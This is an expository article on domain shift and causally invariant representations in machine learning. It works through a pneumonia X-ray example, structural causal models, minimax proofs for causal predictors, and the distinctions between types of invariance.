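# Causally invariant representations and generalisation under domain shift

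## Domains, distribution shifts and causal models

Most machine learning methods assume that a model's training data and the data it is later used on come from the same probability distribution. Distribution shift is the failure of that assumption. One proposed remedy is to learn a causally invariant representation, a summary of the input whose relationship to the predicted quantity depends only on causal mechanisms that stay the same when the setting changes. This approach combines ideas and terms from the statistical study of domain adaptation and the theory of causal models.

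The standard example of domain shift is a diagnostic model moved from one hospital to another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested it on new X-rays from the same two and from a third in Indiana. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance), was 0.931 on the new NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.815 on the Indiana ones. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital from the image almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place in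 the corner of the picture.

To check that the network was exploiting this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With 5% prevalence at each, the AUC was 0.739 on test X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own X-rays and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana data held only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the external figures are rough, and only three of the study's five natural comparisons showed a significant loss. But the pattern has recurred. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems, and a survey by Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), *Causal Transfer in Medical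 Image Analysis*, still describes such failures as frequent.

### Domains, risk and representations

X denotes the input (the X-ray) and Y the label (pneumonia or not). A domain is a setting with its own joint distribution P(X, Y), so each hospital is a domain. Many papers call a domain an "environment". The source domains supply the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model must predict. Domain shift is any difference between the joint distributions of the source and target domains.

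The risk of a prediction rule h in a domain D is its expected loss there, R_D(h) = E_D[ℓ(h(X), Y)]. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A finite sample doesn't determine the risk exactly, so ordinary training uses the average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from the functions a model can express, the one with the lowest average loss on the pooled source data. That function can use any feature that lowers the average, including a hospital's metal token.

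A representation Φ(X) is a function of the input X. A classifier g takes Φ(X) as its input, so the full rule is h(X) = g(Φ(X)). The representation might be the activations of the last hidden layer in a neural network, or a subset of the columns in a table of patient records.

### Three settings, by the data they allow

In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled X-rays from one or more source hospitals and no data from the target hospital. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) adds target X-rays without diagnoses, which hospitals have in large numbers and which cost far less than expert readings. Supervised domain adaptation adds a few target X-rays with diagnoses.

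Domain generalisation and domain adaptation differ in their aims as well as their data. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, point out that causal work on domain generalisation seeks guarantees over a class of possible targets, whereas adaptation has one fixed target, and a method that guards against the worst case may perform worse than necessary on it. With a few target labels, a developer can also compare candidate models directly, and a method has to beat a model trained on those labels alone.

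UDA falls between the two. The learner can see how the target inputs differ, but it has no target labels to hold out, so it cannot estimate its target error by validation, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*. Any guarantee therefore has to come from assumptions about how the domains are related.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

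The usual assumptions concern the factors of the joint distribution P(X, Y), which equals both P(X) P(Y | X) and P(Y) P(X | Y).

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. The second hospital may serve older patients, so its X-rays look different on average, but any given X-ray carries the same probability of pneumonia at both hospitals. Under label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change but P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a bad winter brings more pneumonia but doesn't change how pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

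Conditional shift is a change in P(X | Y). In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish two causes. The disease may take a different form in the new patients, or a different scanner may record the same anatomy differently. They also describe annotation shift, known in the general literature as concept shift, in which the hospitals would label the same image differently, so P(Y | X) changes. Annotation shift may have affected the pneumonia study, since the Mount Sinai labels counted X-rays as positive even when their reports mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

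These categories overlap. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed, so by Bayes' rule P(Y | X) generally changes too. Covariate shift, likewise, generally changes P(X | Y). Some authors reserve "conditional shift" for cases where P(Y) stays fixed. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) follows this usage and calls simultaneous changes in P(Y) and P(X | Y) "generalised target shift". The terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" are useful because they specify which distribution stays fixed, and a method can carry that distribution over to the target domain. If P(Y | X) is stable, a learner can weight each source example by p_target(x)/p_source(x), so that the weighted training set resembles the target. If P(X | Y) is stable, the weights are p_target(y)/p_source(y).

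### Why unlabelled target inputs are not enough

Suppose the only input is whether an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung. Of 100 patients at hospital A, 50 have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the 50 without pneumonia. Hospital B supplies 100 X-rays and no diagnoses, and 35 of the X-rays show a shadow. What the learner knows about hospital B is this:

| Hospital B | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
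|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | a | 35 − a | 35 |
| No shadow | b | 65 − b | 65 |

Every a from 0 to 35 and every b from 0 to 65 fits the X-rays perfectly. A million more X-rays would pin down the totals and leave a and b exactly as free as they were. Here are three ways to fill in the table, next to hospital A, with the errors of the rule "diagnose pneumonia if there is a shadow":

| Per 100 patients | Shadow: pneumonia / none | No shadow: pneumonia / none | Pneumonia cases | Errors of the rule |
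|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Hospital B, covariate shift | 28 / 7 | 13 / 52 | 41 | 20 |
| Hospital B, label shift | 20 / 15 | 5 / 60 | 25 | 20 |
| Hospital B, conditional shift | 5 / 30 | 45 / 20 | 50 | 75 |

Under covariate shift, hospital A's rates of pneumonia among patients with a shadow (80%) and without one (20%) still hold, which gives a = 28 and b = 13. Under label shift, the rates of shadows among the sick (80%) and the healthy (20%) still hold, so the unknown prevalence π must satisfy 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.35, which gives π = 0.25. Each assumption yields a unique answer, but the answers differ. A patient with a shadow has an 80% chance of pneumonia under covariate shift and a 57% chance under label shift. Conditional shift yields no unique answer even if the prevalence stays at 50%, since a can take any value from 0 to 35, with b = 50 − a.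 The last row takes a = 5, where the old rule is wrong for three patients out of four.

The same holds for real images. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, note that infinitely many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit any observed distribution of target inputs. UDA is therefore impossible without an assumption linking the domains, whatever the algorithm or sample size.

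*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the two domains have similar input distributions, that some single classifier in the model's class has low error in both domains, and that covariate shift holds. It proves that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining two assumptions cannot guarantee successful adaptation. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covariate shift cannot replace either of the first two assumptions and is redundant once both hold.

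Covariate shift alone was enough in the table's example because there are only two possible inputs and hospital A has plenty of both. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the source data, P(Y | X) may well be the same for those images in both hospitals, but the learner has never observed it. Ben David and colleagues also warn that reweighting can help greatly in one task and do severe damage in another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

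### Structural causal models

Causal models offer a way to say which parts of a distribution should stay fixed, and why. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. Take five variables: the patient's frailty F, pneumonia Y, a shadow on the lung S, heart failure H, and a mark M that a portable scanner leaves on the image. Suppose that frail patients catch pneumonia more easily and more often get a portable scan at the bedside, and that pneumonia and heart failure can each cast a shadow. An arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph:

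M ← F → Y → S ← H

The equations are F = N_F, H = N_H, M = f_M(F, N_M), Y = f_Y(F, N_Y) and S = f_S(Y, H, N_S). The noise terms N are independent, so the joint distribution is the product P(F) P(H) P(M | F) P(Y | F) P(S | Y, H), where each factor describes the mechanism in one equation.

**Parents, children and spouses.** The parents of Y are its direct causes (here, frailty). Its children are its direct effects (the shadow). Its spouses are the other parents of its children (heart failure). Heart failure matters because it is another possible explanation for a shadow.

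**Markov blanket.** The Markov blanket of Y consists of its parents, children and spouses, here F, S and H. Given these three, the remaining variable M carries no information about Y. A predictor with access to the whole blanket therefore doesn't need any other variables, at least within one domain.

**Interventions.** An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If the hospital orders portable scans for everybody, M takes a constant value, and nobody's risk of pneumonia changes. By contrast, *seeing* the mark M on an X-ray raises the probability of pneumonia, because the mark suggests a frail patient. As *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes, an intervention can also change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence, as when the hospital adopts a new threshold for ordering portable scans.

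**Confounding.** Two variables are confounded when they share a common cause, as M and Y share F. The common cause makes them correlate although neither affects the other. Zech and colleagues found a similar case at Mount Sinai, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers and had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%.

**d-separation** is a rule for reading independence off a graph by checking whether every path between two variables is blocked. A chain (F → Y → S) or a fork (M ← F → Y) lets association through until one conditions on the middle variable. A collider, where two arrows meet (Y → S ← H), blocks the path until one conditions on it or on one of its effects. Pneumonia and heart failure are independent in this graph, but among patients with a shadow, learning that a patient has heart failure makes pneumonia less likely.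 If a set of variables blocks all the paths between two others, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set.

### A domain shift as a change of equations

In this language, moving to another hospital means replacing some equations and keeping the rest. Kostin and colleagues call the variables with altered equations the shift set. Adding a node for the domain to the graph, with an arrow into each of these variables, gives a selection diagram. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that the variable's mechanism is the same in both hospitals. If a set of features d-separates the label from the domain node, the distribution of the label given those features is the same in both domains.

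Ng and colleagues match the familiar types of distribution shift to changes in different parts of the causal graph. Changes to the parents of Y correspond to covariate shift, as when hospital B admits frailer patients. Changes to the equation for Y itself correspond to label shift, but the match is exact only if no input is a cause of Y. Otherwise, a new pathogen would generally also change how common frailty is among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. Changes to the children of Y, such as a scanner that renders shadows more faintly, correspond to conditional shift.

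The choice between covariate and label shift is therefore partly a causal question. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) illustrates this with a collider, where the domain and the label both cause the inputs (domain → X ← Y). Conditioning on X opens the path between the domain and the label, so P(Y | X) will in general differ between hospitals. Assuming covariate shift when the domain acts on the inputs thus means treating the inputs as causes of the label. Diagnosis is usually an anticausal problem, in which the disease causes the symptoms, so label shift is the more natural starting point.

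Castro and colleagues suggest testing the causal direction by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would have changed a radiologist's visual diagnosis, but not a laboratory result from a biopsy. Labels extracted from radiology reports, like most of those in the pneumonia study, are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen the blood tests.

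Describing a shift by its equations does not restrict it, since a new hospital could in principle change all of them. The restriction comes from the independence of causal mechanisms, the principle that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) connects this principle to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few causal factors. In the label-shift row above, if pneumonia causes shadows, the move to hospital B changed only one factor. Prevalence fell from 50% to 25%, while shadows stayed as common among the sick and among the healthy as before. Factorising the same numbers in the non-causal direction changes both factors. The share of X-rays with shadows falls from 50% to 35%, and the chance of pneumonia given a shadow falls from 80% to 57%.

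How sparse real shifts are is an empirical question, and hospitals are not encouraging, because several equations differed at once between Mount Sinai and NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older, most of its X-rays were portable inpatient scans, its pneumonia rate was almost thirty times as high, and its labels came from a more liberal reading of the reports.

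## The argument that correlated features fail and causal ones transfer

One changed equation is enough to ruin a predictor that was the best possible in the source domain. A simple demonstration has two features and a numerical label, such as the severity of a patient's pneumonia:

X1 = N1,  Y = X1 + N_Y,  X2 = γY + N2

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 is a cause of the label, such as a frailty score, and X2 is an effect of it, such as the brightness of the shadow on the X-ray. Only γ differs between hospitals. In the source hospital γ = 1, so severe cases look brighter. In the target hospital γ = −1, as if that hospital stored its X-rays as negatives.

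### The example worked through

In the source domain, X2 = Y + N2 measures the label Y with an error of variance 1. X1 differs from Y by N_Y, which also has variance 1 and is independent of N2. Because the two errors are independent and have equal variance, the best predictor weights X1 and X2 equally, giving (X1 + X2)/2. Least squares gives the same answer. With Var(X1) = 1, Var(X2) = 3, Cov(X1, X2) = 1, Cov(X1, Y) = 1 and Cov(X2, Y) = 2, the weights must satisfy b1 + b2 = 1 and b1 + 3b2 = 2, so both are 1/2.

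Since X2 = X1 + N_Y + N2 in the source, this averaging predictor misses the label by

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = (N_Y − N2)/2,

and its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The causal predictor ignores X2 and predicts X1. It misses by N_Y, so its error is 1, twice as large. On source data nobody would choose it.

In the target, X2 = −X1 − N_Y + N2. The frailty score now cancels out of the average, leaving (N2 − N_Y)/2, and the miss becomes

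Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = X1 + 1.5 N_Y − 0.5 N2.

The error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Predicting zero for every patient would give a lower error of 2, the variance of Y. The causal predictor still misses only by N_Y, so its error remains 1.

The label causes X2, so X2 is spurious only in the sense that its association with the label changes between domains. No amount of source data with γ = 1 would have revealed this change.

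### Where the general argument comes from

The economist Trygve Haavelmo saw in 1943 that a variable's relationship to its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, as Bühlmann (2018) recounts in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) applied this idea to machine learning under distribution shift in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. In their version of the independence of causal mechanisms, P(effect | cause) and P(cause) contain no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In one of their examples, gene splicing, the basic machinery may have stayed the same through evolution, so a model of it could carry over to a species whose genome has different statistics.

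The covariate shift assumption therefore suits problems in which the inputs cause the label, but not anticausal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues also concluded that when the inputs cause the label, extra unlabelled inputs cannot improve an estimate of P(Y | X), because P(X) contains no information about it. In UDA, target inputs can thus show where a causal model will have to predict, but cannot confirm that the label's mechanism has stayed the same. The paper presents these points as intuition and proves no theorems.

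Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, made the idea testable. They showed that in linear structural causal models, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes is the same in every domain produced by interventions on variables other than the label. This may not hold for an incomplete set of direct causes or for a set of indirect causes. They wanted to work in the reverse direction and infer causes from stable predictions. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, returned to prediction and proved a worst-case result.

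Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Mechanisms are separate. Changing the equation of one variable leaves the other equations alone.
2. The shift does not touch the label's own mechanism, meaning its equation and the distribution of its noise.
3. The features include all the causal parents of the label, and no hidden variable affects both the label and its parents.
4. The shift may be arbitrarily large. In particular, it may cut every tie between the label and its effects.

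The conclusion is that the causal predictor, which predicts the average label given the parents, minimises the worst-case risk over interventions on the features.

### The minimax statement and its proof

Let 𝒬 be the set of joint distributions that interventions on the features can produce, and let f_causal(x) be the expected value of Y given that its parents take the values they have in x. The statement is

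f_causal ∈ argmin_f sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[(Y − f(X))²].

The supremum is the error of rule f in the domain where f does worst. No function of the features has a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor.

Suppose that Y = g(parents) + noise, with the noise independent of the parents. The causal predictor is then g. Interventions on the features change neither g nor the noise, so g has an error of Var(noise) in every domain. One permitted shift replaces every effect of the label with pure noise. In that domain the features contain no information about the label beyond what the parents supply, so no function of them can have an error below Var(noise). The worst-case error of any other predictor is therefore at least as large as that of the causal predictor.

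In the linear example, the decisive domain is γ = 0, where X2 is pure noise and no predictor can have an error below 1. The causal predictor has an error of 1 for every γ.

When the noise is not additive, the causal predictor's error can vary with the mix of patients, because some patients are harder to predict than others. The proof still works if, for every shift, there is another with the same distribution of parents in which the effects no longer depend on the target.

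The proof thus doesn't require arbitrarily large shifts. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that one suitable intervention in the set is enough. But at least one must be possible. If γ can only range from 0.5 to 1.5, the averaging predictor's worst error is 0.875, so the causal predictor is no longer minimax.

Unlimited shifts do give a stronger result in linear models, where the causal predictor becomes the only solution. The error of b1X1 + b2X2 in the example is

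(1 − b1 − b2γ)² + (1 − b2γ)² + b2²,

which grows without limit as γ does unless b2 = 0. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the general uniqueness result to Meinshausen, for interventions of any strength on all variables except the label.

### Effects that the shift cannot reach

A shift may be arbitrarily large in some features without changing the equations of others. If the example had a third feature, X3 = Y + N3, whose equation was the same in every hospital, the predictor (X1 + X3)/2 would have an error of 0.5 everywhere, half that of the causal predictor. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) prove a general version in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. In addition to the label's parents, their predictor uses the effects of the label that no intervention reaches, directly or through another effect, and the other parents of those effects. It is at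 least as accurate as the causal predictor in every domain.

An effect of the target can remain useful for prediction even when it is downstream of an intervention. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample that can be put in hospital terms. Half of the patients have pneumonia. Staff send each patient to a fixed scanner, which is always right, or a portable one, which is wrong with probability p. The choice may depend on how ill the patient is, and each hospital may use any policy. No feature causes pneumonia, so the causal predictor gives every patient a 50% chance, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A rule that uses the scan result and the type of scanner has an error of at most p(1 − p) under every policy, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. However extreme the policies are, the causal predictor isn't minimax, because no policy makes the scan uninformative.

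This matters for anticausal problems in general. An X-ray shows many effects of pneumonia but few of its causes, so a predictor restricted to the causes would have almost no information to use.

### A hidden confounder

Suppose that smoking, H, makes patients frail and also makes their pneumonia worse, and that the hospital doesn't record it:

X1 = H + N1,  Y = X1 + H + N_Y

Again H and the noise terms each have variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 gives a slope of Cov(X1, Y)/Var(X1) = 3/2. This is higher than the slope of 1 in the equation for Y because frail patients are more likely to be smokers. In the source domain, the regression has an error of 1.5, and the rule with slope 1 has an error of 2.

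In a target hospital where frailty has other causes, X1 could have the same variance but be independent of smoking. The regression's error would then rise to 2.5, while the error of the rule with slope 1 would stay at 2. The equation for Y is the same in both hospitals, but the distribution of Y given its only recorded parent differs. Fitting a model to the observed parents therefore gives the unstable slope, so "the causal predictor" could mean either that model or the rule with slope 1.

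Christiansen and colleagues defend the causal function, which here is the rule with slope 1. It remains minimax if the possible shifts include at least one that makes the features independent of the hidden variables. It is generally not minimax if every possible shift leaves the confounding in place. For example, making every patient one unit frailer raises the regression's error only to 1.75, still below the causal function's 2. In a linear Gaussian model with a single feature, source data generally do not determine the causal slope, so learning it requires something more, such as an instrumental variable, which changes the feature and affects the label only through it.

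A hidden parent causes trouble even if it is unrelated to the recorded ones. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, split the parents into an observed part C and an unobserved part U. In domain e,

P_e(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) P_e(U | C) dU.

The first factor in the integral is the label's mechanism, which is the same in every domain. The second factor can differ between domains, and when it does, P_e(Y | C) generally changes too.

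Their running example is Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is unrecorded and the non-causal feature X = C1 − C2 + noise is a proxy for it. All variances are 1. Predicting from C2 alone gives an error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. Which features transfer depends on the kind of shift. If the mean of C1 rises by 2 in the target, the error is 6 with C2 alone but 2.5 with both features, because X rises with C1 and so captures part of the change. If the target instead adds noise of variance 16 to X, the error stays at 2 with C2 alone but rises to 5.5 with both.

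Defenders of the theory have also responded to contrary evidence by arguing that premise 3 was not met. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found no advantage for causal features in 16 tabular tasks, and they criticise the theorem's assumptions rather than the theorem itself. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features classed as causal in that study had relationships with the label that changed a great deal between domains, which they take as a sign of misclassified features or hidden confounders. They also grant that one can rarely claim to have recorded every cause of the label. They thus defend the theorem by conceding that its premises often fail. Their reply is also little use to someone doing UDA, who has no target labels with which to check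 whether a relationship has changed.

### A label mechanism that changes

Suppose that new diagnostic criteria give frailty more weight in the severity grade, so that Y = 2X1 + N_Y in the target. The causal predictor relies entirely on the equation for Y, which the new criteria changed, so it now misses by X1 + N_Y and its error doubles to 2. The averaging predictor does better, with an error of 0.75 if X2 responds to the new grade, as a prescribed dose would, and 1.5 if X2 still follows the old grade, as the brightness of a shadow would.

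Schölkopf and colleagues treat this case as concept drift and propose relearning the function from labelled examples in the new domain, which UDA does not have. If the label's mechanism already differs among several labelled source domains, the learner can at least detect the difference. Bühlmann points out that, with enough data and under a standard assumption linking independence to the graph, no set of features will then pass a test of invariance, so the method of Peters and colleagues will not identify any causes. No such test on source data can detect a change that first occurs in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept that invariance in the target is a strong assumption that source data cannot check, but they doubt that anything useful can be said about domain generalisation without a similar assumption.

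A different reply is to stop looking for the causal coefficients. Anchor regression, a linear method that Bühlmann presents as a relaxation, allows the domain to act directly on the label and on hidden confounders. It penalises prediction errors that correlate with the domain. It minimises the exact worst-case error over shifts in the directions seen across the source domains, up to a strength that the user chooses. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) adapts it to cases where the variable behind the shift is unrecorded and only noisy proxies are available. Anchor regression protects against additive shifts, though, so it does not cover new diagnostic criteria, which change a coefficient.

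The assumption that mechanisms are separate can also fail here. Schölkopf and colleagues find it plausible for natural mechanisms, which work the same way whatever their input, but diagnosis is partly a human practice. A radiologist who sees pneumonia every day may be more likely to read a faint shadow as pneumonia than one who rarely sees it. If so, an intervention that changes prevalence also changes how hospitals assign the label, so it alters two equations instead of one.

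Some changes to the label's equation do not hurt the causal predictor. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate its advantage with simulated data, y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise, where s is 1 in training and −1 in one of the tests. They call r non-causal, and the model that ignores r predicts better when the sign flips. But if this is a structural equation, r is a cause of y, and flipping s changes the label's mechanism. The flip does not hurt the model that uses only x because reversing the sign of the omitted term leaves that term's variance unchanged. The example above avoids the problem by making X2 an effect of the label.

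### A parent recorded with changing noise

Hospitals often record a cause imperfectly. Suppose the database holds W = X1 + V, where V is measurement error. The source hospital measures frailty exactly, so V = 0 there. The target hospital uses a quick questionnaire, and V has variance 1. With γ = 1 in both hospitals, the causal predictor predicts W in the target hospital, misses by N_Y − V, and has an error of 2. The averaging predictor's error rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because it puts half as much weight on the bad measurement.

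In general, the causal predictor's error is 1 + Var(V), which has no upper limit, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. It fails because W is an effect of the label's parent, not a parent of the label, and W's own equation changed when the hospital switched to the questionnaire. The premise that all parents are observed fails even if the database column has the same name in both hospitals.

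If the target hospital knew the variance of its measurement error, it could halve the weight on W and reduce its prediction error to 1.5. The hospital can see from its inputs that the variance of W has doubled, but a more varied patient population would also double it, and then the original weight would be correct. Machlanski and colleagues acknowledge that causal features recorded with too much noise may be useless for prediction. They add that changes in the amount of noise can help researchers discover which features are causal.

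### The worst case, the average and the actual target

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the worst case. For a given target, it gives an upper bound on the causal predictor's error but doesn't imply that other predictors will do worse there. The averaging predictor has half the causal predictor's error if γ stays at 1 or rises to 2. The causal predictor has the lower error only if γ falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62.

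The conclusion also doesn't cover the average error over targets. Suppose that γ varies among hospitals around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averaging predictor's mean error is then 0.625, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. For a model of this form, with a new γ drawn for each domain, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that if γ has a mean of zero, the invariant predictor is on average at least as good as one fitted to the pooled source domains. If the mean isn't zero, their guarantee requires γ to vary enough.

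The worst case is the right standard when someone has a reason to cause it. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that sets premiums by a car's colour and its number of safety features. Customers who learn the formula can lower their premium by choosing another colour, which doesn't change their risk of an accident, whereas adding safety features does reduce that risk. Caution also makes sense when nobody knows how large the shifts will be. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to a limited set of shifts is never worse than the causal function in the worst case over that set, but can be worse if the real shifts fall outside it.

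In UDA the learner has one target and can see its inputs, so it need not guard against every γ if it can assume that X1 affects X2 only through the label. Under this assumption, Cov(X1, X2) = γ in the example, so the target inputs reveal that γ = −1. The learner can then switch to (X1 − X2)/2, which has an error of 0.5 in the target. But suppose instead that γ is still 1 and that technicians at the second hospital have begun to adjust the exposure for frail patients, so that X2 = Y − 2X1 + N2. The two features then have the same joint distribution as under γ = −1, with variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of −1, so the learner cannot tell the two situations apart from any number of unlabelled X-rays. The switched predictor has an error of 2.5 in the second situation, while the causal predictor has an error of 1 in both.

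## What counts as a causally invariant representation

The argument for causal predictors requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every domain. Papers on domain shift also use "invariant" for at least four other properties, and a representation can have one of these properties without the rest. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, observe that methods built on different definitions of invariance often contradict each other, and that none of them consistently beats ERM on benchmarks of real shifts.

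### Five properties with one name

Write P_e for the distribution in domain e, and g for the classifier that takes Φ(X) as its input.

- **Predictive invariance:** P_e(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every domain. A given value of the representation means the same chance of pneumonia at every hospital.
- **Marginal invariance:** P_e(Φ(X)) is the same in every domain. Every hospital produces the same mix of values, whatever those values mean.
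- **Conditional invariance:** P_e(Φ(X) | Y) is the same in every domain. The sick have the same mix of values at every hospital, and so do the healthy.
- **Equal risk:** R_e(g(Φ(X))) is the same in every domain. This depends on the classifier as well as the representation.
- **Counterfactual invariance:** Φ(X(z)) = Φ(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of some attribute Z that the model should ignore. X(z) is the input that the same patient would have produced if Z had been z. If Z is the imaging equipment, the representation takes the same value whichever machine makes the image.

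Checking predictive invariance, conditional invariance or equal risk requires labels from every domain, while checking marginal invariance requires only inputs. Nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly from data, because nobody has the X-ray that the same patient would have had on another machine.

Five comparisons between two hospitals, A and B, separate these properties. One is the label-shift example from before, where pneumonia is half as common at B but shadows still appear in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The shadow has conditional invariance but lacks predictive invariance, because a patient with a shadow is less likely to have pneumonia at B, where the disease is rarer, than at A. The rule "diagnose pneumonia if there is a shadow" is wrong for a fifth of the sick and a fifth of the healthy, so its risk is 20% at any prevalence.

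Now suppose the representation is frailty. At both hospitals 60% of frail patients and 10% of the others have pneumonia, but half of A's patients are frail and 80% of B's. Frailty has predictive invariance, and the best possible rule at both hospitals is to diagnose pneumonia in frail patients only. Yet this rule makes 25 errors per 100 patients at A and 34 at B. Wang and Veitch list a shared best classifier as a separate kind of invariance, but it doesn't imply equal risk either, as this example shows. In linear Gaussian models predictive invariance does imply equal risk, as Kühne and colleagues note, because the label is equally uncertain at every value of the features.

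Suppose instead that B stores its images as negatives. Half of the images at each hospital have a bright patch, but 80% of the patients with a patch are sick at A and only 20% at B. The patch then has only marginal invariance. Or suppose B has a more sensitive scanner, which shows shadows in 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and half of the patients are sick at both hospitals. Missed cases fall from 10 per 100 patients at A to 5 at B, while false alarms rise from 10 to 15, so the risk is equal by coincidence.

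In the last case, the representation is the mark that a portable scanner leaves on the image, and both hospitals order portable scans by the same policy for the same kinds of patients. The mark and pneumonia therefore have the same joint distribution at both hospitals. But the mark is not counterfactually invariant, because a fixed scanner would not have left it.

| Representation and shift | Predictive | Marginal | Conditional | Equal risk | Counterfactual (equipment) |
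|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow; pneumonia is rarer at B | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Frailty; more patients are frail at B | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Bright patch; B inverts its images | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Shadow; B's scanner is more sensitive | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Scanner mark; both hospitals share a policy | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

When prevalence differs between domains, the three distributional properties are almost incompatible. Predictive and marginal invariance together fix the joint distribution of representation and label, and so they fix the prevalence too. For a yes-or-no label, Bayes' rule gives

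odds of disease given φ = (odds of disease) × P(φ | sick) / P(φ | healthy).

Conditional invariance keeps the likelihood ratio of φ between the sick and the healthy constant, so the odds of disease given φ change with the prevalence. If prevalence differs between domains, predictive invariance therefore fails unless φ separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. Conditional and marginal invariance can then both hold only if φ has the same distribution among the sick as among the healthy, which makes it useless for diagnosis.

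A causally invariant representation has predictive or conditional invariance because the mechanisms that link it to the label stay fixed. Whether a representation qualifies always depends on the set of domains. The scanner mark qualifies for hospitals A and B, but not if the set also includes a hospital that orders portable scans for everybody.

### Invariant sets and causal sets

If the representation is a subset of the recorded features, a developer who knows the causal graph can check predictive invariance without any data. The selection diagram is the causal graph plus a shift node, with an arrow to every variable whose equation differs between source and target. If the chosen features d-separate the label from the shift node, the distribution of the label given those features is the same in both domains. The converse holds only under faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain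 no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, two changed equations could cancel exactly, and a set of features that does not d-separate them would still be invariant.

Kostin and colleagues illustrate the test with a graph for skin cancer. It has two causes of the disease, GP and SE, and two symptoms, MC and MT. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes the equation for MC. This creates the path shift → MC ← cancer between the shift node and the label. Because MC is a collider, the path stays blocked as long as the model does not use MC. The set {GP, SE} therefore passes the test, and so does {GP, SE, MT}, although MT is an effect of the disease. If the equation for MT has changed too, the larger set fails. Kostin and colleagues cannot tell from source data whether that equation has changed, so they keep both sets as candidates and use a few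 target labels to choose between them.

The pneumonia graph, M ← F → Y → S ← H, shows that adding variables to a set can break invariance and then restore it. Suppose hospital B differs only in having more patients with heart failure, H. Frailty alone, {F}, is invariant. Adding the shadow S breaks the invariance, because conditioning on S opens the path shift → H → S ← Y. Heart failure causes more of the shadows at B, so a shadow is weaker evidence of pneumonia there. Adding H as well blocks the path again, because the model can then account for each patient's heart failure status. Under this shift, even the scanner mark M alone is invariant, and so is the empty set, with which a model predicts the prevalence for every patient.

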